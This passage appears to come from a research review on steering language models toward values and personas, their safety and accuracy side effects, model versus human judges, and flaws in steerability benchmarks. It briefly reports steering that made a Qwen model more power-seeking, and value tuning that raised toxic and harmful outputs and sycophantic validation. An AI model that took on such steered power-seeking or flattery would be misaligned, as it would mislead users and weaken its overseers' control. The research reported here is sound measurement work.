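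The methods differed greatly in strength. In instruction-tuned OLMo 2, the target value appeared in 2.7% of texts by default, 3.9% after training, 53.8% with a prompt and 56.4% with both. Comparing the side effects of prompts and training in the instruction-tuned models would therefore mostly mean comparing strong steering with weak steering. Prompting alone had no effect on pretrained Llama 3.1, where the target value appeared in 8.8% of texts after training and 27.4% with both.

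Steering toward one value often brought related ones with it. Creativity came with innovation, justice with fairness, and honesty with respect and transparency. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, so the labelling model may have given one passage two labels. That can't explain why instruction-tuned models steered toward deception most often expressed transparency and accountability, or why those steered toward violence most often expressed respect and understanding. Arora and colleagues attribute these results to earlier safety training. Respect and understanding were also common under most other targets, so testers should subtract how often each value appears by default before calling it a side effect.

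Steering toward any of the 15 values also made the models' language more human-like, with more expressions of empathy and validation. The researchers measured this with a benchmark of 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a personal history. One model claimed to have a physical body more often when steered toward humour. Claims to have desires, which were common by default, became less common.

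An increase in validation that occurs whichever value is targeted may have little to do with the values. It could come from the training pairs, which were drawn from datasets meant to make assistants more helpful. Arora and colleagues compared the steered models with the original ones. Comparing them with a model trained on random pairs from the same datasets would show how much of the increase comes from the data. The increase matters to users either way, because an assistant that validates whatever they say can make them overconfident.

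### Links among values

A map of which values influence which others would help testers predict this spread. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to build one for 17 values in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models a questionnaire while varying the models' assigned role and activations, then drew the map with an algorithm that infers cause and effect from correlations. An arrow from one value to another means changing the first should change the second. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a second map based on Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often other values changed in new tests when one value changed.

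| Model and steering method | Models' map: expected to change | Models' map: not expected | GPT-4o's map: expected to change | GPT-4o's map: not expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, activations | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, activations | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The map built from the models' answers was somewhat useful, although about half of the values that should have stayed the same also changed. The values that GPT-4o's map marked as affected changed less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values have a different structure from human values. But they had no human answers to compare with, and their list includes items that aren't in Schwartz's theory, such as anxiety disorder and aesthetic interest. The result shows only that the models didn't behave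 as GPT-4o's map predicted.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) does use human data and reports a close match. When prompts gave models value profiles, the correlations between their values formed Schwartz's circle, as Rozen and colleagues had found. Both results can be true, because a model can know which values usually go together in people and apply that knowledge when a prompt names a value, while changing its role or activations has less orderly effects. *Human Values Matter* (2026) also steered models with prompts and scored how well the resulting changes fitted human correlations, reporting 0.47 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes these scores as high, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what random changes would score.

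Some apparent links between two values are general effects of steering. Suppose steering toward tradition raises conformity by 8 points. If it raises the other values by 5 points on average, only 3 of the 8 points are specific to conformity. If conformity also tends to rise 1 point more than other values whatever the target, only 2 points reflect a link between tradition and conformity. Abootorabi and colleagues corrected for both tendencies before comparing their results with Schwartz's circle.

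They also compared the activation directions with the circle. In the pretrained version of Qwen 3.5 9B, the similarities between difference-of-means directions correlated at 0.46 with those in the theory, compared with 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version. Directions trained only to produce the target answers steered about as well but had no significant correlation in either version. This may explain why methods that succeeded equally on the target value moved related values differently.

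### Knowledge and reasoning

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues reported that assigning a model a social identity could bring implicit biases into its reasoning, but the models they tested are now several generations old. More recently, in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six open models with 12 personas, including a mathematician, a writer and a safety monitor, each described at three lengths.

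| Test | No persona | Shortest persona | Longest persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, with expert personas | 71.6% | 68.0% | 66.3% |
| Refusal of attempts to bypass safety rules, with a safety monitor persona | 53.2% | 62.1% | 70.9% |

Longer personas lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, more than shorter ones did, but they also improved safety more. Both effects were stronger in models with more training in following system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes a model prioritize following instructions over recalling facts.

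On open-ended tasks, which a judge model scored on a ten-point scale, long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. In one case, a small model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to answer as a mathematician. Some of the gains came from tidier formatting, which the judge model scored higher.

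Every persona, including those with no relevant expertise, improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The benefit seems to come from having a longer prompt. Without a neutral control, a tester who compared only the expert persona with no persona would have credited the improvement to expertise.

None of these personas specifies a set of values, so they are indirect evidence about value steering. Arora and colleagues found that inducing values had almost no effect on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and that steering toward honesty improved the instruction-tuned models' scores on a test of truthfulness. By contrast, they describe a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer led to more factual errors and more agreement with users' mistakes. That study used responses that GPT-4 had rewritten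 to sound warmer, whereas Arora and colleagues selected existing responses. The results may differ because of the data or because the training changed the models by different amounts. Telling which would require comparing models trained on each kind of data at equal levels of warmth.

### Safety

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to 154 Schwartz value profiles. Of these, 140 came from respondents to a European survey, and 14 were extreme profiles that prized a single value or group of values. They also trained neutral controls on unrelated data.

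| Version of Llama 2 7B | Toxic text | Negative text about disfavoured groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Tuned on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Tuned on grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Tuned on summaries of dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Prompted with value profiles | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Tuned to value profiles | 30.9% | 18.5% |

After tuning to value profiles, the model produced far more toxic text than any of the controls, which supports the claim that the tuning made it more toxic. The training texts contained almost nothing toxic. The rate of negative text also more than doubled after value tuning, but this is weaker evidence of an effect because the rate rose in every control and was highest after training on dialogue summaries.

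The results also depend on the test, which a single safety score would hide. On three categories of harmful request, the tuned models' answers were no more harmful than the original model's. For requests involving deception, their answers averaged 3.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.51 for the original.

*SteeringSafety* covers more types of behaviour, with 18 datasets in nine areas. Siu and colleagues steered three small models to change how often they refused requests, stated falsehoods or showed bias, then measured what happened in the other areas. They call the side effects *entanglement* and calculate them as

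$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i^{\text{default}}\right)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the score on unrelated dataset $i$. If one of four scores rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and the rest stay the same, entanglement is about 7 points. Squaring the changes treats improvements and harms alike, so testers should also report each change with its sign.

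Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, changed most, and in the worst case its score fell by 76%. Steering against false statements also shifted political answers, from 25 points to the right to 28 points to the left, depending on the model. An auditor who tested only one model could mistake such a shift for a general political effect of the method.

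Some side effects are avoidable. Siu and colleagues found that steering only on prompts resembling the target cases often reduced side effects without reducing success, although it worked poorly for bias. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adjusted a steering direction that made a Qwen model more power-seeking. The original direction raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers by 9.9 percentage points. The adjusted direction brought that share to 2.7 points below the default and kept 93% of the intended effect, so most of the loss of safety in this case didn't come from the increase in power-seeking.

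The steering method can change which personas seem safest. When Li and colleagues used prompts, the safety rankings of personas were similar across all four standard models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96, but these rankings did not predict the results of activation steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, a conscientious, agreeable persona was among the safest with a prompt and the least safe with activation steering. The reversal remained after the researchers matched how strongly the persona came through in answers to harmless questions, though a second persona they checked the same way did not reverse. On the Gemma and Qwen models, prompting was the riskier method overall, so a safety result for one combination of model and method may not apply to another.

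### What the target itself implies

A model steered toward tradition should give more traditional advice, and counting that as a side effect would penalize it for succeeding. One way to separate the two is to divide the total change on a test into three parts:

$$s - d = (n - d) + h + e$$

Here $d$, $n$ and $s$ are the scores of the default model, the neutrally steered model and the model steered toward the target. The term $n - d$ is the effect of steering of any kind. The human difference, $h$, is how much people who hold the target value differ on the same test from people who resemble the default model. What remains, $e$, is the side effect specific to this target. In a hypothetical test of a model steered toward tradition:

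| Test | Default | Neutral steering | Steered toward tradition | Human difference | Specific side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises keeping a family custom | 40% | 41% | 66% | +20 | +5 |
| Solves mathematics problems | 80% | 77% | 76% | 0 | −1 |
| Refuses dangerous requests | 90% | 91% | 95% | 0 | +4 |

The target implies most of the change in advice, and the remaining 5 points suggest that the model exaggerates. Mathematics scores fell by 4 points, but steering of any kind would have caused 3 of those, so choosing a different value would hardly help. The increase in refusals is a benefit if the requests are dangerous. The tester should also include harmless requests to check whether the model now refuses more often in general.

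The human difference is often hard to obtain, and Choi and colleagues relied on published psychology instead. They argue that their models became less safe because they expressed the target values faithfully. Some of their results fit this argument. For example, models tuned toward achievement produced less hate speech, and studies of people also link achievement with less direct violence. But models tuned toward power gave fewer harmful answers about violence, even though people who prize power tend to be more accepting of it. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the training texts on power often argued for preventing violence. Universalism was also associated with more harmful answers about deception, which is hard to explain by a value centred on everyone's welfare.

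Telling the models to disregard universalism reduced the average harmfulness of those answers from 3.43 to 2.69, more than a general safety reminder did. But the instruction also works against the steering, so a tester would have to check how much universalism was left before calling it a better trade-off.

Even a change that the target implies, such as greater hostility to a minority, can be unacceptable in an assistant. Developers of assistants should therefore set limits on the total change in safety scores, $s - d$, as well as on the unexplained part.

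## Choosing who judges whether a perspective is rendered faithfully

A formula can score multiple-choice answers, but someone has to read a speech or a piece of advice to score it. Suppose a tester steers a model toward the views of blind Americans and asks for a short statement on immigration. Almost any reader can tell whether the statement favours more visas, but not every reader can tell whether a blind person would recognize it as something they or their friends might write.

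| Judge | Questions it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | Does the text fit the written description of the target? Roughly what share of the group would agree with it? | It may reward fluent text that gets the person wrong |
| General crowd workers | Which side does the text take, and is it clear? | They may mistake a stereotype for a good portrayal |
| In-group raters, who belong to the group | Would members of this group recognize the view as one of theirs? | They are harder to recruit, and they disagree with each other |
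| The represented person | Is this what I think, and are these my reasons? | They can speak for only one person |

*VALUEFLOW* ranks texts against anchors, which makes a model judge's scores steadier, but the model is still not a member of the group whose perspective is being judged.

### Estimating a group's average judgement

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make a statistical case for using models as judges. They study *perspective-taking*, which means estimating how members of a group would judge something instead of giving one's own judgement. If $Y_h(x)$ is 1 when group member $h$ finds a comment $x$ toxic and 0 otherwise, the quantity to estimate is the average over the group $g$:

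$$f^*(x,g) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim g}[Y_h(x)]$$

A woman doesn't know what share of all women would find a comment toxic, and neither does a model. Both are estimating the same unknown number, so the tester can compare their mean squared errors. For the average of $k$ estimates, the error has three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias (average error), $V$ is the variance of single estimates, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between different estimators' remaining errors. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last part of the formula.

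Suppose people underestimate the share by 10 points on average, with $V = 0.04$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. The error is 0.050 for one person and 0.023 for ten, and adding more people cannot bring it below 0.020. One estimate from a model with a larger bias of 15 points but a variance of only 0.001 has an error of 0.0235, which is less than half of one person's and slightly above that of ten people.

The experiment used 120 online comments. About 55 women and 54 men, but only about 15 non-binary people, rated each comment for themselves, and the share of each group who called it toxic served as the true value. Other people and a range of models then estimated each group's share. For all three groups, single estimates from the GPT models had less error than single estimates from people, mostly because the models' estimates varied much less. People also tended to underestimate how many would find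 a comment toxic, and women were especially inaccurate about men.

One model estimate of women's judgements was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings, which is a lower bar than it may seem. If 70% of women would call a comment toxic, one woman's rating has a mean squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The average of four women's ratings has a mean squared error of 0.0525, so it typically misses by about 23 percentage points. A model that only matches four raters on such a comment is cheap and useful, but a tester who can afford 50 raters should use them.

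Low variance can also make a wrong estimate look reliable, because asking the model again returns nearly the same answer. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B had a variance of about 0.001 and an average bias of 0.098, while the pretrained version had a variance of 0.033 and an average bias of 0.009.

### Where the estimates get worse

Letting a model reason before it answered often made its estimates worse. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning and found what they call *criterion drift*, in which the model stops estimating how people would react and starts applying its own definition of toxicity. For example, when a comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic, but the true figure was 89%.

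In these examples, reasoning lowered the estimates, so whether it improved accuracy depended on the model's estimates without reasoning. Non-binary raters found the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Qwen3 8B's estimates averaged 79% without reasoning, so lowering them reduced its error. Qwen3 32B's averaged 61%, which was already below the raters' figure, so lowering them increased its error.

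Some models also did worse than people on a test that requires telling groups apart. A model can get a low error by learning which comments most people dislike, without using the group's identity. The researchers therefore correlated the difference between two groups' true shares on each comment with the difference between the estimates. For men and non-binary people, estimates by members of each group had a correlation of 0.31. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 32B, had significantly lower correlations of 0.05 to 0.08, but the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03, which is only modest evidence in a comparison of 19 models. GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning did about as well as people. For women and men, no model differed significantly from people.

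Error also rose in all 16 models tested on a second dataset when the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Some of the increase may come from the human averages, because a narrower group has fewer raters. But for several models, error fell when the target narrowed from Generation Z to less educated Generation Z men.

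Both datasets concern toxic or unsafe text, and Amin and colleagues warn against extending their result to politics or cultural values without new tests.

### A good average and a faithful portrayal

A model could correctly estimate that 55% of blind Americans favour more visas and still write a statement that no blind person would recognize as faithful. The statement has to get one person's reasons, priorities and way of speaking right together. Averaging also treats disagreement within the group as noise, although two members who disagree may each recognize a different text as faithful.

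*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) uses six measures of similarity to compare models' answers with two kinds of human writing. The 3,200 participants either wrote as members of a group or imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions with a persona prompt.

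The first question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On questions where identity is relevant but doesn't define the answer, such as immigration, the figures were 27, 32 and 15 out of 48, respectively. When GPT-4 answered about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

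Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Online text rarely records who wrote it, and a phrase like "a blind person" is often written by someone who is not blind. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers closer to those of group members, though differences remained.

The effect disappeared when the task was judging whether messages were toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers. Amin and colleagues tested models on nearly the same task, so their result doesn't show that a model would detect a misportrayal. A judge that was trained on the same kind of text as the steered model may share that model's outsider's view.

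### Model judges on hard cases

A model judge usually reads a persona and a response, then gives one overall score. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges can tell a faithful response from a similar but unfaithful one. In its hard test, the persona might be highly agreeable, and one of the wrong responses might have been written for a highly extraverted persona instead. Both responses are friendly and suit the conversation.

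Their alternative, PRISM, asks a judge model three questions, one each about what the response is trying to do, how it relates to the other person, and its style of language. For each question, the judge chooses between a description that fits the persona, a neutral one and one that doesn't fit. The score is the average probability of the fitting description, so the method needs a judge model whose token probabilities are available.

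The table shows two measures on the hard test, in percent. Strict accuracy requires the right response to score higher than every wrong one. Pairwise accuracy compares the right response with one wrong response at a time and gives half credit for a tie.

| Judge | Strict, one overall score | Strict, PRISM | Pairwise, one overall score | Pairwise, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.9 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 75.9 |
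| Mistral | 20.0 | 54.9 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 36.5 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6 | not tested | 78.9 | not tested |
| Human annotators | 75.0 | not tested | 90.5 | not tested |

Scoring by dimensions helped every open model, but strict accuracy overstates the gain. It counts ties as failures, and a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 5 often gives two responses the same score, whereas PRISM's probabilities almost never tie. Judging by the published figures, Llama tied on 31% of pairs in the easier test. Qwen gains 32 points in strict accuracy but only 9 on the pairwise measure, where it leads GPT-5.4 by just 2 points.

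Combining the dimensions may also matter less than scoring them with probabilities, as PRISM does. With Llama, the language-style question alone had a strict accuracy of about 61%, as good as all three together. Telling GPT-5.4 to consider the three dimensions before giving an overall score raised its strict accuracy only to 46.6%. A fairer comparison would also score the single overall question with probabilities.

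Model judges can also be too literal. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had models explain what people meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Trained raters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the explanations. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one explanation described the interviewer as astonished. The human raters gave it 4.89 out of 5 on average, while Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer hadn't said this explicitly. Claude gave full marks to another explanation that stayed on topic but that the human raters scored at 2.22. Claude did identify the same two weakest models as the human raters, so Han and colleagues recommend using such judges only for screening.

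### Whether reward models follow a stated profile

A reward model scores responses by how much people should prefer them, and developers use its scores to train language models. If the reward model ignores a user's profile, training with it may move the language model away from what that user wants.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two reward models and four ordinary language models could use a user's profile to pick which of two responses the user would prefer. Each profile contained four style preferences, such as warm or concise, and about 200 value statements based on a real World Values Survey respondent. The best accuracy was about 75% with the full profile and over 99% with only the relevant preferences. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant information.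 The gap still suggests that judges struggle to find the relevant preferences in a long profile. Similarly, Poole and Jahanbakhsh got better advice by listing only the relevant values.

When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the judges chose the one that matched the style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. Without a profile, they favoured secular answers. A judge with these biases could approve a statement that sounds like the target but expresses someone else's values.

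Demographic labels have even less effect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) scored each answer option in OpinionQA with seven open reward models, all now old, and converted the scores into a distribution. The three kinds of demographic prompt that Santurkar and colleagues had used barely changed how well the distributions matched the named group (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without the prompt.

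Elle also found that the unsteered models matched people with incomes below $30,000 especially well. This may be partly due to the even-split effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reported, since low-income people's answers were among the most evenly spread.

### Asking people whether a text represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people to judge how far responses represented their own perspectives. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, measures whether one unsteered response covers the range of views on a subject, but the rating question would work equally well for steered text. Each of 1,208 Americans wrote a short opinion on each of three questions, then rated from 1 to 5 how far each of eight models' responses represented their perspective. They also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers used the votes to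 group people with similar views. A viewpoint counts as covered if its holders give the response an average rating of at least 4. The models covered about 39% of viewpoints on average.

The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to predict the ratings on 15 political questions. For each prediction, they gave it the person's written opinion and their ratings of the other seven responses. Its average error was 0.66 points, while averaging those seven ratings gave an error of 0.70. The judge therefore added little to the ratings, which a tester would have to collect from the person anyway.

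Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the benchmark's human and automated results. They calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time, which left the other seven models' human scores in the ranking. Comparing the eight human scores directly with the eight predicted ones gives a correlation of only 0.26. A developer who used the automated judge to choose the most representative model would have picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first on the predicted scores but seventh on the human ones.

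### Accuracy and legitimacy

Wang and colleagues argue that groups should speak for themselves even when outsiders mean well. Carers and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own requests for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Sighted researchers have put on blindfolds to study blindness instead of working with blind people. Using a language model as the judge could repeat this pattern if it approves a portrayal on behalf of people who never saw it. The objection would apply even if the model predicted their judgments perfectly, because they would still have had no say.

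People don't know what the rest of their group thinks just because they belong to it. The members who join a panel may be unusual, and a panel of three can easily miss the majority view. Members may also prefer a flattering portrait to a true one. Where recruiting members is slow or impossible, the practical alternative to a model is often a few outsiders, whose estimates tend to be worse than the model's.

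The two arguments conflict less once the tester separates estimating how a group will react from approving a portrayal as faithful. A model can reasonably sort through hundreds of drafts or predict a broad group's reactions to them. But claiming that a system represents a group faithfully requires the group's own ratings, and Amin and colleagues accept that direct participation may matter more than statistical accuracy when the stakes are high. If members disagree about a portrayal, the tester should report the split, because an average could make a text that half the group rejects look moderately faithful.

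### Validating a judge against people

Before relying on a model judge, the tester needs a set of texts that group members have rated. The set should include steered answers, statements by real members, imitations by outsiders, and texts written to represent a similar group. A judge that scores the imitations as highly as the members' own statements isn't measuring fidelity.

Human agreement sets the limit on how well any judge can do. If $r$ is the reliability of one person's ratings, the reliability of an average of $k$ people's ratings is

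$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In the study by Han and colleagues, single ratings had a reliability of about 0.5, and averages of three had about 0.75, as the formula predicts. Even a perfect judge would correlate with such an average at only about $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$, and one more human rater at about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.75} = 0.61$.

A judge with a correlation of 0.4 is therefore worse than one additional group member, and one with 0.7 is better but still below the limit. If the limit is low, the tester should collect more ratings or ask a clearer question before attributing a low correlation to the judge.

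The judge also has to beat a simple baseline, such as the average rating that the same people gave to other texts. If the purpose is to rank models, the tester should replace all the human ratings with the judge's at once and check whether the ranking stays the same. The tester should also report results for each group separately, because a judge that works for women may fail for non-binary people.

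A judge that passes can score the remaining texts. Group members rate a new sample whenever the steered model, the target or the judge changes.

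## Checking whether a steerability benchmark can be trusted

A benchmark turns a tester's choices of target, answer format, score and judge into a fixed set of tasks, so that anyone can test a new model and compare it with older ones. A flaw in any of those choices then affects every score that people publish with it. In their review of psychological testing for language models, Ye and colleagues call a test *reliable* if its results are stable across time, contexts and raters, and *valid* if it captures what it is meant to measure. An audit can check both by asking six questions in order:

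1. What is the steering target, and does a correct answer require the model to move toward it?
2. Where do the correct answers come from?
3. What would guessing, an unsteered model and people score on the same items?
4. Does a repeated run rank the models in the same order?
5. Could the items or answers have been in the models' training data?
6. Does the score predict what a model does in use?

### Where STEER-BENCH gets its questions and answers

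*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) used 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums in 19 domains as steering targets. Parenting was paired with childfree, for example, and keto with vegan. For each topic that both forums discussed, GPT-4o received 50 comments from each forum, without the forums' names. It then wrote three open-ended and two multiple-choice questions, along with the answer each forum would give. The researchers repeated this four times per topic with different comments. They used the open-ended answers as examples for steering a model and the multiple-choice questions to test it.

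The benchmark contains about 2,700 different questions, roughly half its stated total of 5,552. That total counts each question twice, once per community, and matches what 347 topics would produce if the researchers had discarded nothing. They did discard unclear questions, and their counts for the 30 pairs add up to 5,441. Only 16 of the different questions concern abortion, so each model gives just 32 answers in that domain. Qwen 2.5 32B scores 81.2% there and the larger 72B version scores 68.8%, a difference of four answers.

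GPT-4o also wrote the answers, so any misreading of the comments becomes part of the answer key. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour models that resemble GPT-4o. A tester could check this by having a different model write the answers and seeing whether the ranking changes. Model-made labels are common in this field. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) collected 317,200 feedback pairs from 1,586 synthetic Americans and used human judges to check how well models played them.

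*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) instead takes its labels from Reddit votes in 6,919 communities. The votes come from real people, but Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the two counts. People may also upvote something because it is funny rather than because they agree with it.

### The human and model scores

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models and report that human experts reach 81% accuracy while the best models reach about 65%. The two figures aren't comparable. The humans were four volunteers familiar with Reddit, and they chose between two options, while the models chose among four. A standard correction for guessing is

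$$s = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. It gives 0.62 for the humans and 0.53 for the best model, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to 9.

The 81% may be a Cohen's kappa rather than an accuracy. The volunteers' combined answers agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa of 0.815, and kappa already corrects for chance with the same formula. With two equally likely options, a kappa of 0.815 means that the answers matched about 91% of the time. If the 81% is this kappa, the fair comparison is 0.82 for people against 0.53 for the best model, a much larger gap than the published one. The human sample was also small. Each form had 30 multiple-choice questions, so an accuracy of 81% on one form has a standard error of about 7 points.

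The unsteered scores are more useful. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | No steering | Examples on other topics | Community's name only | Examples on the same topic | Same-topic examples and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.7% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
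| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3% | 53.6% | 62.0% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6% | 26.1% | 31.4% | 30.6% | 31.1% |

Llama's accuracy was 54.9% before steering, which added about 10 points. An unsteered model isn't told which community the tester has in mind. If the two communities' answers always differed, each of its answers could be right for only one of them, and its accuracy could not exceed 50%. The two communities must therefore share an answer on at least about a tenth of the questions, and probably on more, since Llama will sometimes pick an answer that is wrong for both communities.

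A stricter score would use only the questions on which the two communities differ and give credit only if the model picks the right answer for both communities. A model that ignores the steering would then score zero.

### Adopting a perspective or knowing a community

STEER-BENCH tests different abilities depending on what the prompt contains. With only the community's name, the model must rely on what it learned in training about the members' views. Examples on the same topic often let the model infer the answer, because GPT-4o wrote some of them from the same comments as the test question.

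Giving a model examples on other topics comes closest to testing whether it can pick up an outlook and apply it to something new. Those examples raised the accuracy of the three strongest models by only 3 to 5 points and slightly lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Sonnet did best when given only a community's name, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it already knew the communities.

Some questions are also about a discussion rather than its topic. For example, one question is what comparison people often make between bears and men when debating which is safer to meet in a forest. An outside observer could answer it correctly without taking either side.

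STEER-BENCH therefore mainly tests whether a model can identify the view that GPT-4o attributed to a community. That is part of steerability, since a model can't express a view it can't identify. Testing whether the model adopts the view would require free text or decisions on topics that the examples don't cover.

### Repeated runs, reporting errors and contamination

Chen and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and published one score per model and condition. With about 5,400 answers, the standard error of each score is at least 0.6 points, so the top three models, at 64.6%, 64.5% and 64.1%, are effectively tied. Their order was the same with 12, 24 or 36 examples in the prompt, which is mildly reassuring.

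Errors in the published tables matter more than sampling noise:

- Mistral 7B scores 64.2% with same-topic examples in the main results, but no higher than 63.0% in any single domain. Its domain results average about 54%, which would move it from second place to tenth. The paper's remark that Mistral gains unusually much from examples depends on the higher figure.
- Llama 3.1 8B scores 43.2% in one table and 54.9% in another for the same condition.
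- The prompt captioned as examples without the community's name contains the name, and the one captioned as examples with the name leaves it out. The captions may simply be swapped.

DeepSeek-V3's result also looks like an error. Its accuracy in STEER-BENCH is close to guessing in every condition, including the one without steering, so Chen and colleagues may have collected or read its answers incorrectly. They suggest instead that the model knows little about English-speaking communities because its training data were mostly in other languages. That is less likely, because DeepSeek-V3 came first of 17 models at identifying a community's preferred answer in *CommunityBench*, which also uses Reddit.

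Chen and colleagues used comments from 2024 so that little of the material would be in the tested models' training data. Newer models may have been trained on both the comments and the benchmark, which is public. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, from September 2026, still takes 26 of its 38 datasets from a collection of persona questions published in 2023.

Reading a community's comments during training can make a model more useful to someone who wants that community's view, unlike memorizing the benchmark's answers. A tester can distinguish the two by using the same procedure to create questions from comments posted after the model's training ended, then comparing its accuracy on the old and new questions. Hu and colleagues argue that SimBench largely avoids the memorization problem because it asks for a distribution of answers instead of a single correct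 one, though the training data may also include published poll results.

### PERSPECTRA, persona-conditioned evaluation and AI Steerability 360

Other recent tools often appear alongside steerability benchmarks but measure something else. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests how well a model understands arguments, without steering it. Its source material is 762 short arguments on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo, each of which GPT-4o rewrote in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. The model being tested must count the distinct opinions in a passage, match a rewritten argument to its original, or decide which side a mixed passage favours. Human reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten arguments and rated their faithfulness to the originals at 4.92 out of 5 on average.

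| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Count the opinions | 44.0% | 36.2% |
| Match an argument to its original | 90.6% | 85.4% |
| Identify the side that a passage favours | 85.6% | 76.4% |

People count the opinions in a comment correctly less than half the time, which suggests that the boundaries between opinions are unclear. For example, "trophy hunting helps conservation" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities" count as separate opinions, but one comment can easily make both points. GPT-4o mini's counts were off by 0.94 on average and people's by 1.01, although Nie and colleagues write that people clearly beat every model on all the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.6% on the two-option task, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably unusable. The matching task could help a tester choose a judge model, because a model that confuses two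 arguments on the same side can't check whether a steered answer gives the right reasons.

*Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds personas from different backgrounds to an existing benchmark and introduces a new one. Some models' results drift by almost 12 percent from the baseline. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much real people from those backgrounds differ, since a farmer and a student may want different advice. But if a model refused fewer dangerous requests, that would be a safety problem whatever the persona.

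*AI Steerability 360*, the IBM toolkit by Miehling and colleagues, relies on the tester to define the target and the correct answers. It makes several parts of the audit easy because it can compare steered models with an unsteered one, repeat each test and vary the steering strength. In its main example, the researchers increased Qwen 2.5 1.5B's attention to instructions such as "do not use any commas", and used a reward model to score the quality of its answers. Both instruction following and answer quality got worse beyond a moderate steering strength.

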